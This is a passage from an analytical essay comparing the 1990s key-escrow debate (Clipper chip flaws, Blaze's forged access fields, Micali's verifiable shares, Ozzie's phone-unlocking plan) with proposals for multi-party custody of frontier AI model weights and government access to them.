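Susan Landau, a computer security specialist at Tufts University, praised the principles but thought the proposal violated them. She pointed out in *Exceptional Access* (2018) that a silent participant stays hidden only if the company misleads users about who is in the conversation, which conflicts with the fifth principle. Telephone companies had never promised their customers end-to-end encryption, so wiretapping with a crocodile clip broke no such promise. Changing how the devices agree on keys would also make the system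 more complicated and so more likely to contain mistakes.

Landau gave an example of how quickly such trust can disappear. The Guardian had wrongly reported that WhatsApp contained a security backdoor, and some journalists and human rights workers considered moving to less secure services. Experts were able to correct the story quickly because WhatsApp had published a technical description of its system. Experts could not have given the same reassurance if the company had been adding hidden participants. In May 2019 a coalition of civil society groups, researchers and companies also objected in an open letter published in Privacy International's *Ghosts in Your Machine* (2019).

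Landau's objection is strong because it applies Levy and Robinson's own test. But it does not show that every possible method would fail that test, and Landau wanted American police to adopt the principles.

### Elected governments and company boardrooms

The British government has recently put more weight on who should make the decision. In November 2026 a tribunal confirmed that the government had secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read customers' iCloud data. A government spokesperson responded that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world should be no different. The spokesperson said such decisions belonged with "democratically elected governments and independent judges, not in the boardrooms of technology companies" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

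This is a serious argument, since voters cannot remove Apple's directors. But for almost two years the government had refused to confirm that the order existed, and voters cannot hold it accountable for a decision they don't know about. The government's democratic argument is much more consistent with Levy and Robinson's sixth principle, that transparency is essential, than with its own secrecy.

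Similar disputes have begun over AI. In February 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic 72 hours to remove restrictions on military use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract and be labeled a security risk. Anthropic refused. National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) compared this dispute with the one over Clipper, though it wrongly described the chip as mandatory. It traced the Pentagon's position partly to 2018, when Google employees protested a program to analyze drone footage and the company declined to renew its contract. According to the article, the Pentagon concluded that it could not base its AI strategy on cooperation that a company might withdraw. The Commerce Department's order in June, which cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models, rested on a related claim that the state may decide who uses a model that affects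 its security.

The US government is well placed to enforce such claims. Exponential View's *The classified frontier* (2026) observed that only a few laboratories can train frontier models and that nearly all of them are in the US, which makes the models "in principle, seizable". It predicted that the US would choose which other countries got access. But the government has less control over imitation of the models. Anthropic caught three Chinese companies that had together held more than 16 million conversations with Claude to gather training material for their own models.

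Access to model weights differs from a wiretap because a government that obtains the weights gains a new ability, which it can apply to any number of tasks for as long as it keeps the file. A wiretap order names a target and expires, and Clipper's decryption device was supposed to delete the key afterward. The White House could therefore argue that the police were only keeping a power they already had. To cover model weights, Denning's safeguards would need a substitute for the single target and the end date.

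### The weights at Los Alamos

The US government already has at least one set of model weights on its own computers. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative and armed guards brought the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, as Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff at the laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, installed the model on Venado, one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

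OpenAI was a willing partner. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had announced that the company would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, for researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By August 2025 the machine was on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said researchers would use it to study subjects including the aging of plutonium and protection against biological threats. The laboratory's director for high-performance computing told Vox that he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on" the model.

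Holding the weights gives a government more control over a model than an ordinary contract does. OpenAI can close an ordinary customer's account, but it can't remotely shut off a model on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. Neither Vox nor the laboratory's August announcement explained whether OpenAI could withdraw the model or review how the laboratories used it. Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so the delivery now matters more as a precedent than for what that copy can do.

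### Assured access and assured refusal

Clipper's supporters wanted to guarantee authorized parties access to the key, whereas multi-party custody is meant to ensure that unauthorized parties are refused. Clipper's designers wanted some of both, so they divided the key and required proof of legal authority.

The choice of threshold affects both aims. Suppose each of nine custodians has a 10% chance of failing to answer a proper request and a 10% chance of granting an improper one, independently of the others. If any two can release the key, proper requests almost never fail, but 23% of improper ones succeed. If all nine must agree, improper requests almost never succeed, but 61% of proper ones fail. With MacAskill's threshold of six, each kind of mistake happens less than 1% of the time. A sensible threshold can therefore largely achieve both aims, as long as everyone agrees on which requests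 are proper.

That agreement is missing when a government asks for the weights. Suppose a US court orders the custodians of a jointly held model to hand its weights to the US government. Someone who reasons as Denning did about Clipper would consider this an authorized request, and a custodian who refused it would have failed. MacAskill might consider the order a seizure of the kind that dividing the key is supposed to prevent. Changing the threshold can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about who has the right to the weights.

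Police access to encrypted calls and joint custody of model weights require different behavior from custodians. Clipper's agents had to release a key once they had proof of legal authority, and Levy and Robinson did not want companies to second-guess a warrant. A custodian with so little discretion cannot restrain a government that writes its own orders. Police need to decrypt calls in or near real time, without the suspect's knowledge, whereas joint custodians of a model need time to consider a request, and each must know about it.

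Ordinary escrow largely avoids this problem. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) noted that the parties can see all the terms and that the law sets the escrow agent's duties. A group of governments could try to copy this by agreeing in advance that a request is authorized only if, say, six of the nine support it. The group would then have assured access, while any member acting alone would be refused. But this would not satisfy the principle behind the British statement on Apple, because even though a company would no longer make the decision, foreign governments could outvote a country's elected government.

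Joint custody of a model can restrain a government only if it begins before that government receives the weights, because a government with a complete, readable copy does not need to ask the custodians for access. Denning could recommend Clipper as a reversible experiment because the escrow agents could destroy their keys if it went badly. Handing over weights, like losing them to a thief, is much harder to reverse.

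## The cryptographers' case against escrow, and how far it applies to weights

In May 1997, three years after Denning defended Clipper before Congress, Abelson and ten other specialists argued that any system meeting the government's requirements would make encryption less secure and far more expensive, however well engineers designed it. Their report grew out of a meeting at Sun Microsystems that January, and they revised it in June 1998. They attributed most of these problems to the requirements themselves. Joint custody of model weights has different requirements, so only some of their objections apply to it.

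### How escrow weakens encryption

According to Abelson and colleagues, governments wanted key recovery to give them access without the user's knowledge, to be built into virtually all encryption, and to deliver keys within two hours at any time of day or night. Businesses wanted almost none of this. A company afraid of losing its own files can put a spare key in a bank's safe deposit box, tell its staff the key is there, and wait for the bank to open. It has almost no use for a spare key to a phone call, because callers can start again with a new key if the first one fails.

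With ordinary encryption, the text can be read only with the user's key. Escrow adds a second way to read it, which the user does not control. Because wiretaps are secret, the user also can't see when this second way is used, and so can't object if an escrow agent releases a key by mistake or to an impostor. Abelson and colleagues thought this removed the first line of defense, since the owner of the data has the most reason to notice misuse.

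The people who run the system can also abuse it, out of greed or ideology or because someone is blackmailing them. Whole organizations may do the same. A national police agency, for example, might use its access to help its own country's companies.

Escrow also collects secrets in one place. A thief who wants the secrets of a thousand companies must normally break into each one, but if a single escrow agent serves them all, breaking into that agent might be enough. Every encrypted file or message would have to indicate where the authorities could find its key, which would also show attackers where to go. The simplest designs are among the worst in this respect. In one, every user's software encrypts its keys with the agent's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data but not to decrypt it. Engineers can check such a system fairly easily, but whoever steals the agent's matching secret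 key can read everything. Several commercial products worked almost exactly this way.

Dividing the secret among several agents reduces this danger, but Abelson and colleagues did not think it solved the problem. Splitting a key in two would at least double the agents' costs. Police would still need the parts quickly, so someone would have to build a fast system for assembling them, and a thief could attack that system or steal the assembled key. Critics complained that the 1997 edition had assumed one giant central system. The group answered that the risks came from what governments wanted the system to do, so a system of many small agents would have the same risks.

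Escrow also removes forward secrecy, the property that stealing today's keys does not help anyone read yesterday's messages. Two phones can achieve it by agreeing on a new key for every call and erasing it when the call ends. An eavesdropper who records someone's calls all year and steals the phone in December still can't decrypt the recordings, because the old keys no longer exist. An escrow system must keep a way to recover those keys in case the police ask for them, and someone has to guard it for years instead of for the few minutes of a call.

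Key escrow would have had to work at an enormous scale. Abelson and colleagues counted more than 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and expected 100 million internet users by 2000, with hundreds of billions of recoverable session keys. For each request, an agent would have to confirm the officer's identity, check the court order and the dates it covered, find the right key, deliver it securely and record the transaction. Few if any secure systems did such work at that scale and speed. Identifying officers electronically would not remove the difficulty, because it relies on keys too, and a thief with an officer's signing key could forge requests for more keys.

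Encryption is fragile even without the added requirements of escrow, and small changes often introduce fatal flaws. Outsiders found flaws in the NSA's design for Clipper, even though the NSA may have been the world's most advanced cryptographic organization. Escrow agents would need trusted staff around the clock, governments would need to certify products and agents, and developers would take longer to release software. The total cost might reach many billions of dollars. Users would depend on their agent for years, and in that time it might relax its security, go bankrupt or come under a competitor's control while still able to decrypt their data.

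### What the cryptographers left open

Abelson and colleagues neither endorsed nor condemned any particular proposal. They did not judge how much access would help the police, or whether other methods would help as much. They left policymakers and the market to weigh the benefits against the costs, with the burden of proof on those who wanted escrow. They conceded that small key-recovery systems are not difficult to build and that many organizations already had ways to keep their own data available, but nobody knew how to run a very large system without leaks.

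The same eleven, joined by Matthew Green, Susan Landau, Michael Specter and Daniel Weitzner, returned to the subject in July 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*. Steven Bellovin, who worked on both reports, explained why in *Keys Under the Doormat* (CircleID, 2015). In the 1990s the US government had denied any intention of banning encryption without escrow, but now the FBI's director and the British prime minister were calling for mandatory access. Encryption also had more uses than before, so a way around it would be more complicated and riskier. And because people in far more countries used it, disputes over jurisdiction would be worse.

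Bellovin said the overall message was unchanged but pointed to a new list of questions for supporters of access. Until those supporters published precise details, they could not dismiss criticism by saying they had something else in mind. A CircleID article (2015) listed the main concerns as a retreat from the best current security practices, greater complexity, and concentrated targets for attackers. The group had limited itself to technical questions in 1997, but the new report went beyond them. Fortune (2015) quoted its warnings of severe damage to innovation and considerable harm to developed countries' "moral authority".

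In *Testimony of Prof. Matt Blaze*, Blaze (2016), one of the original eleven, told a congressional committee that specialists did not understand the problem well enough to measure how much escrow weakens security, let alone say how much weakening would be safe. He also argued that many developers would put as little work as they could into an access feature because it does nothing for users, and that the feature would probably account for a large share of a product's exploitable defects.

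In 2015 Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine to help break the deadlock. FCW's *Inconclusive encryption report straddles ongoing policy debate* (2018) reported that their study deliberately avoided firm recommendations. According to a summary reposted by Angela Guess, the study concluded that government access would weaken a product's security "to some degree", while a lack of access hampers investigations. People can therefore still disagree about whether the loss of security is worth accepting.

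Ten of the original eleven later opposed client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device searches its contents for the authorities. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued that the law must treat such scanning like wiretapping, because it gives government agencies access to private content. Throughout, they were concerned with the security of ordinary people's communications and devices.

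### Objections that weaken or reverse

The cryptographers objected that escrow ends exclusive control, but that is the purpose of joint custody of weights. Their concern for privacy also matters much less for weights, because unlocking a model's weights does not expose anyone's messages or photographs. A company's wish to be the only holder of a dangerous model deserves less protection than a citizen's wish to talk in private.

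Weight custody is also much smaller in scale than key escrow. Escrow agents would have kept the means to recover hundreds of billions of keys, nearly all of which the police would never request. MacAskill's nine founders would guard the key to one model, or a few. Their representatives could know one another personally, like colleagues who recover a lost key inside a company, and would be harder to fool with a forged request than an agent serving 17,000 police forces. They could also take days over a decision. Such a small, slow and open arrangement is much closer to the business systems that Abelson and colleagues thought feasible than to the government systems they opposed. The burden would fall on one project instead of on everyone who uses encryption.

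Secrecy is also a less serious problem for weights. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) identifies hard-to-detect, large-scale abuse as a recurring concern in the encryption disputes. Escrow made such abuse more likely because the police needed to hide each release of a key from the user. Custodians of a model don't need to hide releases from each other, and their rules can require that every custodian be told of every request.

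National security could bring the secrecy back. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, discusses a 2026 US executive order under which the government gets a voluntary preview of certain models before any other partner. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI thinks decisions about AI access are quietly moving out of open politics. If custodians adopted similar rules, outsiders might not know which models the custodians held or whom they had allowed to use them.

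The forward secrecy argument against escrow hardly applies to weights. Callers don't need their encryption key after a call ends, but a model's owner wants to keep the weights for reuse. Someone must therefore guard the weights for as long as they remain dangerous, whether one party holds them or several do.

### Objections that survive

Insiders remain a danger, though a threshold of six means that several would have to cooperate. Abuse by whole organizations may be a greater concern than it was with Clipper, since the custodians would be governments with their own armed forces and industries. Careless insiders can also do more harm than they could have with Clipper. If one of Clipper's agents had lost its component of a key, the police could not have listened to that phone, but its owner could still have made encrypted calls. But if custodians lose too many shares of a model's key, the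 model's owners can't unlock it.

Model weights are already in one place and worth stealing, so custody does not create a valuable target the way escrow did. Dividing the key makes each custodian a less attractive target and shifts attackers' attention to wherever the key shares and the encrypted weights are brought together.

The consequences of a leak are also worse for weights than for most escrowed keys. If a thief steals a user's key, the user can adopt a new one, which protects future messages but not those the thief has already recorded. If a thief steals the key to the weights but has not yet copied the encrypted file, the custodians can encrypt the weights again with a new key. Once the thief has the readable weights, no new key will help. An escrow system that wrongly released one phone key in a thousand would expose one phone in a thousand. Custody of a single model is much smaller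 in scale, so mistakes are less frequent, but each is far more serious because it can expose the whole model.

The objection about complexity also applies to weights. Blaze told Congress that doubling the size of a system generally makes it more than twice as vulnerable, because each new part can interact with all the others. Compared with a single well-defended holder, joint custody adds shares, rules for approving requests, and staff and equipment in several countries, and any of these can contain mistakes. Blaze's point about incentives applies too, because a developer that accepts joint custody only under government pressure has little reason to make it work well.

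Police would have used escrowed keys rarely, whereas a popular model runs all day. Constant use brings back some of the time pressure that worried Abelson and colleagues. If a data center fails at night, its operators will want the model running again within minutes, and six governments may not answer that quickly. The easy solution is to let the operators keep an unlocked copy.

### When custody becomes escrow

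Custody fails at its main purpose if the developer keeps an unlocked copy of the weights. The developer can use that copy without asking the custodians, just as the owner of a Clipper phone could make calls without asking the escrow agents. Like those agents, the custodians hold shares that provide another way to gain access but don't let them control the developer's use.

Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from a developer that holds them alone, and a 10% chance of stealing any one custodian's share, independently of the others. If the weights can be unlocked only with six of nine shares, the thief's chance of success falls below one in 15,000. If the developer also keeps a working copy, the chance returns to 10%, and the shares give no protection against theft. If the developer keeps that copy and only two shares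 are needed, the chance rises to 30%, three times the risk with no custodians.

| Argument against escrow | If the shares are the only way to the weights | If the developer keeps a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a way in | Reverses, since the developer loses its sole access | Applies, since the custodians are an additional way in |
| Insiders may abuse it | Applies, but several must cooperate | Applies, and the developer's staff need no custodian's help |
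| It creates a rich target | Applies where the shares and weights come together | Applies there and at the developer |
| It destroys forward secrecy | Hardly applies | Hardly applies |
| It is too large to run securely | Weakens greatly | Weakens greatly |
| It is too complicated | Applies, especially if the model must restart quickly | Applies, but under less time pressure |
| It works in secret | Weakens if every custodian sees every request | Returns if custodians can unlock the weights without telling the developer |
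| It costs too much | Weakens | Weakens |

Holding shares alongside the developer's working copy could still preserve a model if the developer lost its own files, and could guarantee partners access to a model they had paid for. But it can't prevent the developer, or a government that takes over the developer, from misusing the model.

Whether MacAskill's plan would give the founders real control depends on whether the data centers' operators would have to delete the readable weights after each approved task. If operators could keep them indefinitely, the founders would in practice have little more than a backup. This may stay unsettled for some time, because Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as part of a line of research that the organization does not currently plan to continue.

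### Published comparisons of encryption and AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an early attempt to draw lessons for AI from the history of encryption. It noted that both technologies consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. It suggested that governments might therefore control AI by default much as they had controlled cryptography. The point about hardware is weaker now because developers train frontier models on large numbers of specialized chips.

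In RAND's more detailed study of historical analogues, Vermeer asked, among other things, whether newcomers could easily develop a technology and whether governments could control some physical part of it. Nuclear technology was hard to develop and depended on materials governments could track, while encryption was easy to develop and had no comparable physical part to control. Vermeer therefore thought the nuclear model might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on controllable equipment, and that the warning from encryption applied most directly to AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. Aggressive controls on that kind of AI could fail and also damage the economy.

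Frontier models are currently closer to the nuclear case, because they require enormous investment and scarce chips. But Vermeer also advised policymakers to be wary of any mechanism that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, which is a fair warning about custody. American export rules probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined people could still get it. The rules also encouraged designers to include deliberately weak options in technical standards. As late as 2023, researchers were finding resulting flaws in a radio standard that emergency services use.

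Vermeer's study is less useful on custody itself. It mentions key escrow only in passing, partly as a feature that could exempt a product from the export rules, and does not discuss shared custody. Most of its evidence about encryption concerns those rules, and the companies subject to them wanted to sell their products to as many customers as possible. A developer with a closed model, by contrast, has its own commercial reasons to keep its weights secret and prevent copies from spreading, though it may resist sharing control.

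Many later comparisons have the same limitation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) repeats the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on software that anyone can copy almost for free. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens open weights to encryption, contrasts both with uranium-enrichment centrifuges, and concludes that governments should focus on controlling hardware. Both arguments are persuasive about files already in circulation, but they apply much less to weights that have never left a secure data center.

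A sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for information security professionals, also notes that the US government could not recall encryption software after it had spread abroad, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. When the government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company said it had to disable both for everyone because it had no practical way to sort users by citizenship. Governments can therefore control access to a hosted model much more easily than they could control encryption software.

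Vermeer found that encryption was a government technology with no meaningful commercial use before the 1970s. Some comparisons get this history wrong. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) mentions key escrow as part of a pattern of governments asserting control over strategic technologies, but it describes cryptography as commercially developed and only later subject to government control. This history matters because US officials were trying to keep an advantage they had long held in encryption, while private companies have led the development of frontier AI.

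The National Law Review draws a more useful principle from Clipper: changing a security system for one powerful user weakens it for all users. This is relevant to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic remove restrictions from its models. It is less relevant to who should hold the weights, because changing the custodian doesn't necessarily change the model's safeguards.

The closest comparison of escrow designs concerns a different problem, tracing the person responsible for an anonymous AI agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) compares escrow by the Chinese state with a threshold scheme in which several institutions must cooperate to reveal an identity. It judges the threshold scheme better at resisting abuse but harder to run, because institutions across the country would have to manage and replace their shares, and legitimate requests would fail if too few of them responded.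 In practice the state would also appoint the institutions, so their independence would be "institutional, not mathematical". The independence of nine governments holding shares of a model would be institutional too. Shamir's scheme guarantees that five shares reveal nothing, but it can't guarantee that six governments would each decide independently to combine theirs.

### Evidence that would change the comparison

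The best evidence on complexity would come from a published custody design that outsiders had tried hard to break. Blaze found Clipper's flaw within about a year of the chip's announcement. If a complete design for weights, including its software and procedures, survived several years of such attempts, the cryptographers' warnings about complexity would look too pessimistic for systems this small. The questions they asked supporters of access in 2015 suggest that a reasonable first condition is for supporters of custody to publish enough detail for others to test.

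A trial with a less dangerous model could test the prediction that constant use turns custody into escrow. It would need to record how often operators asked for the weights, how long the custodians took to answer, and how many readable copies existed outside the custodians' control. If operators worked for a year without keeping a spare copy, that would count against the prediction. The trial should also record whether the custodians learned of every unlocking. If governments demanded secret access, the arrangement would be much closer to Clipper, and the 1998 objections would apply with most of their original force.

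Comparing weights with keys could also mislead for a more basic reason: a rival company can train a model that does the same work as a stolen or locked one, while nobody can make a working substitute for another person's key. Even perfect custody would protect very little if tests showed open-weight models trailing the leading closed ones by a few weeks instead of several months, and the escrow record would then be a poor guide. If the gap in dangerous abilities grew to several years, weights would be almost as hard to replace as a key, and the cryptographers' warnings about insiders and concentrated targets would matter even more.

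## How escrow systems failed technically

Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories found a way around Clipper's access mechanism three years before he, Abelson and other colleagues published their general warning about escrow. His method left the chip's encryption intact and let people use it while preventing the police from recovering the key.

### Inside the chip

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified as secret. Skipjack scrambled 64 bits at a time in 32 rounds, using an 80-bit key. The government invited five outside experts to examine it. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) estimated that a purpose-built machine costing $1.2 billion might try every key in a year. They also concluded that the cipher would be just as strong if its design were public, so keeping it secret protected the escrow rather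 than the calls.

The Skipjack cipher held up reasonably well to outside scrutiny after the government published it in June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported on their first week of work in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Their main result was an attack on a version with three of its 320 simplest operations removed. The five experts of 1993 had examined the cipher first and postponed their verdict on the whole system because engineers were still designing the escrow arrangements, which is where the problems turned up.

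Each chip permanently stored a serial number, a unique key, and a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. In *Key Escrowing Today*, Denning and Smid described how a workstation in a secure facility made the unique key from random values that both escrow agents supplied. The workstation then split the key into one component for each agent using exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. If the key were 1011 and the first agent's random component were 0110, the second agent would get 1101. Applying exclusive-or to the two components gives back 1011.

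At the start of a call, each chip sent the other a "law enforcement access field" of 128 bits. It had three parts:

| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Told the police which key to request |
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's unique key | 80 bits | Let the police decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Let the receiving chip detect a false field |

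The chip encrypted all of this again with the family key, so an ordinary eavesdropper could not even read the serial number. An authorized wiretap was meant to go as follows:

1. The police passed the tapped line through a decryption device, which opened the access field with the family key and displayed the serial number.
2. They sent the number to both escrow agents and certified that the wiretap was lawful.
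3. Officers from each agent took the right component from a safe and carried it to the police on a disk.
4. The device combined the components into the chip's unique key and used it to decrypt the session key.
5. The session key decrypted the call, including the other person's side of it, because both phones used the same one.

The designers planned to replace the couriers with electronic delivery and complete the process within two hours. When Denning and Smid wrote in September 1994, the agents had not yet released a key in a real case.

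Escrowed access depended on the access field traveling with the call, so a Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field that passed its check. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside the field was correct. It could only test a 16-bit checksum computed from the session key and other data that both chips had. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string would pass about once in 65,536 tries.

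### Blaze's search

Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA invited him to its headquarters after he and Steven Bellovin posted a sober summary of one of its briefings. The agency gave him prototype cards that plugged into a computer and contained a chip with all of Clipper's functions. It asked him to look for interesting applications and agreed that he could publish what he found.

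The card was much easier to study than a telephone because software could send it data and read its output. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, began with simple tests of what the card would accept. It rejected an access field left over from an earlier session key and a genuine field with any one of its 128 bits changed. The designers had clearly thought about these obvious ways of cheating.

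Random guessing worked. Each guess took about 38 milliseconds, so an average search lasted 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes. A user with 60 cards could expect to find a valid field in under 45 seconds. Any other Clipper device would accept the field, but its serial number and session key were meaningless. Investigators who opened it would not know which key to request, and no key would have helped them. Blaze credited another researcher, Ken Shirriff, with suggesting the weakness in an online discussion that January.

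The method let users escape the wiretap, but not read other people's messages or forge signatures. Blaze thought it arguably made users safer, because an attacker might exploit the access field. It was useless for ordinary telephone calls. Callers negotiate a new session key each time, so they cannot search in advance, and 42 minutes is too long to wait for a connection. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's phone had no external connection for testing guesses and timed out if a valid field did not arrive quickly. The method was more practical for email, faxes and stored files. Blaze built a small file-encryption program and found the delay almost invisible, because the search could run in the background.

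Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow had quicker options. They could encrypt the access field, or omit it and have the receiving device generate a valid one for itself. Blaze considered these methods the hardest to prevent but less of a threat than a forged field, which worked with anyone who owned a normal Clipper device, because they required both people to modify their software. One skilled programmer could also have written the necessary software and distributed it online to people with no skill.

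### The government's reply

The government answered within weeks. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* stressed that users' privacy was intact and that the search took too long for telephone calls, citing a figure of 28 minutes from Blaze's May draft. The designers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could disable the access feature with enough time and trouble. NIST thought people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a phone without escrow or a second layer of encryption.

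This reply was sound for telephones, and wiretaps on telephones were what the police wanted most. But it was weak for the card that Blaze had actually tested, which the government intended for secure email. The remark about simpler methods was also an odd defense, since it excused the flaw by saying that escrow was even easier to bypass in other ways. Moreover, both parties had to use those simpler methods, whereas one party could forge the field alone.

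NIST also explained why the checksum was so short, in a technical fact sheet that Ferguson (1994) forwarded to the cypherpunks mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. Manufacturers had at first opposed any checksum, because line noise could corrupt the LEAF and make a valid call fail. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stay within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 bits. The serial number had needed only 25, but the designers lengthened it to 32 so that several manufacturers could make chips, which left 16 bits for the checksum.

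If the seven bits that went to the serial number had gone to the checksum instead, an average search at Blaze's speed would have taken 3.7 days rather than 42 minutes. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken about five years with one card, but only a month with 60. A 64-bit checksum would have made the search impractical, but Blaze pointed out that it would have required a longer field and new engineering throughout the system.

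Blaze also considered simpler repairs, but most of them hurt honest users. If the card took two seconds to check each field, every legitimate connection would become noticeably slower, while a patient cheat could still find a bogus field that passed in about a day and a half. Denning and Smid said that production cards would count faulty fields and pause or lock up after too many. Frankel and Yung objected in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995) that an attacker could then disable someone else's device by sending it bad fields, making such devices unsuitable for ambulance or police services. Blaze's neatest suggestion was for the chip to send only 64 bits of the encrypted session key and use the freed space for a longer checksum. Government wiretappers would then have to find the missing 16 bits by trial, which would take perhaps a few seconds per call.

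### Borrowed access fields

Frankel and Yung then found a problem that no checksum could fix. Using two genuine Clipper chips, they showed that one could send an access field made by the other. The receiving chip accepted the field because it was valid, and nothing in the system tied a field to the chip that had encrypted the message.

A criminal can call an honest person, keep a copy of the field that the person's phone sends, and attach it to a later conversation with an accomplice, provided that conversation uses the same session key as the first call. Police who tap the later conversation will find the honest person's serial number and ask the escrow agents for that person's key. The key may let them read the criminals' messages, but it also opens the innocent person's calls. A defendant could also cite the serial number as evidence of having been somewhere else. Frankel and Yung imagined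 two corrupt officials who call the president and the vice president and then reuse the fields from those calls.

The attack was harder if the two phones chose the session key jointly, as AT&T's did, because the criminal could not then dictate the key. Frankel and Yung also believed that the designers could have prevented it by making each session key depend on the identities of both chips. But they described a variation in which two cooperating callers sent genuine fields that belonged to a different session key. The callers would appear to an investigator to be following the rules, and the decrypted call would look like random noise. To stop them, the chips would have had to authenticate every message, which would have made the chips much slower.

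### Shares that custodians can check

Clipper's escrow agents had to trust the workstation that made their key components. In *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems*, Micali (1993) considered this a serious weakness because whoever programmed the chips briefly knew each whole key and could keep it. The actual procedure was more careful than Micali assumed, since officers from both agents were in the room and a program erased the keys afterward, but it still relied heavily on one machine.

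Micali's own design used public-key encryption and needed no secret cipher or special chip. Users would choose their own pairs of public and private keys and divide the private key among, say, five federal judges. But a criminal could give the judges five meaningless numbers instead. In Shamir's scheme, a custodian cannot tell a genuine share from a false one, which is harmless when people are protecting their own secrets but a serious problem when they don't want the custodians to be able to recover the key.

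Micali solved this by letting each custodian test a share without seeing the others. A small example with three custodians shows how. Let everyone agree on the numbers 2 and 11. A user picks the shares 3, 4 and 9, and the private key is their sum, 16. The public key is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 11. The user also publishes a test value for each share, computed in the same way:

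- 2³ = 8
- 2⁴ = 16, which leaves 5
- 2⁹ = 512, which leaves 6

Each calculation here keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The custodian who receives the share 9 computes 2⁹, gets 6, and knows that the share matches its published value. A false share of 2 would give 4 and fail. The office that publishes the keys then multiplies the three published values, 8 × 5 × 6 = 240, and gets 9, which is the public key. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so this proves that the three shares add up to a private key that matches the public key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the published values to the shares.

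Micali also wanted to limit what the police could read. In one version of his scheme, users would have a separate key for each month, and a court could order the custodians to release only the keys for the months a warrant covered. Clipper's cryptography did not enforce any such limit.

Micali acknowledged that criminals could avoid using the system. If other encryption were illegal, a court could at least convict them of using it, much as one convicted Al Capone of tax evasion. If it remained legal, they would have to exchange keys in secret and find someone to make their equipment. He claimed only that the government would not have built criminals a nationwide system for private communication.

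### Keys hidden inside keys

In *Failsafe Key Escrow*, Kilian and Leighton (1994) reported that the US government had recently licensed Micali's technology, and showed how criminals could abuse it. Users chose their own keys, and a public key is a number long enough to hide a message in. A criminal could choose an official public key whose digits contained a second, "shadow" public key. The judges would receive genuine shares of the official private key, and those shares would pass every test. But the criminal's friends would extract the shadow key and encrypt their messages with it, and the judges couldn't decrypt them because they held no shares of the matching private key.

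The government's directory would then distribute and certify the criminals' keys. Officials could not easily remove them, since they had no way of knowing which entries contained a shadow key. With RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption, the shadow key could be about one and a half times as long as the main number in the official key, and so potentially harder to break.

As a remedy, Kilian and Leighton proposed that the government and the user choose each key together, which would leave the user too little freedom to hide anything. Choosing keys jointly would also protect people who might otherwise base a secret key on their birthday. They accepted that criminals could still use an entirely different system and aimed only to avoid helping them.

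Frankel and Yung objected that in some forms of public-key encryption, only the recipient's private key opens a message, so the police would need the keys of everyone a suspect writes to in order to read what the suspect sends. The suspect's own key would open only the messages the suspect receives. They compared this to letting the post office open a whole neighborhood's mail because a criminal was writing to people there. Micali's paper described a partial solution, in which an exchange at the start of each conversation would let one person's key open both sides, but it worked only if both parties followed the procedure.

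### Ozzie's proposal for locked phones

Designers returned to key escrow after Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default. In April 2018, Wired's *Cracking the Crypto War* presented a plan by Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft. The plan dealt with phones the police had physically seized, which is an easier problem than tapping calls.

Each phone would generate a secret PIN that could unlock it, encrypt the PIN with the manufacturer's public key, and store the result. Police with a warrant would read the encrypted PIN from the phone and send it to the manufacturer. Trusted employees would decrypt it in a vault with the company's private key and send it back. Unlocking a phone this way would destroy a small component and permanently freeze the contents, so the police could not plant evidence and the owner could see what had happened. Each PIN would open only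 one phone, and nobody could use the system remotely.

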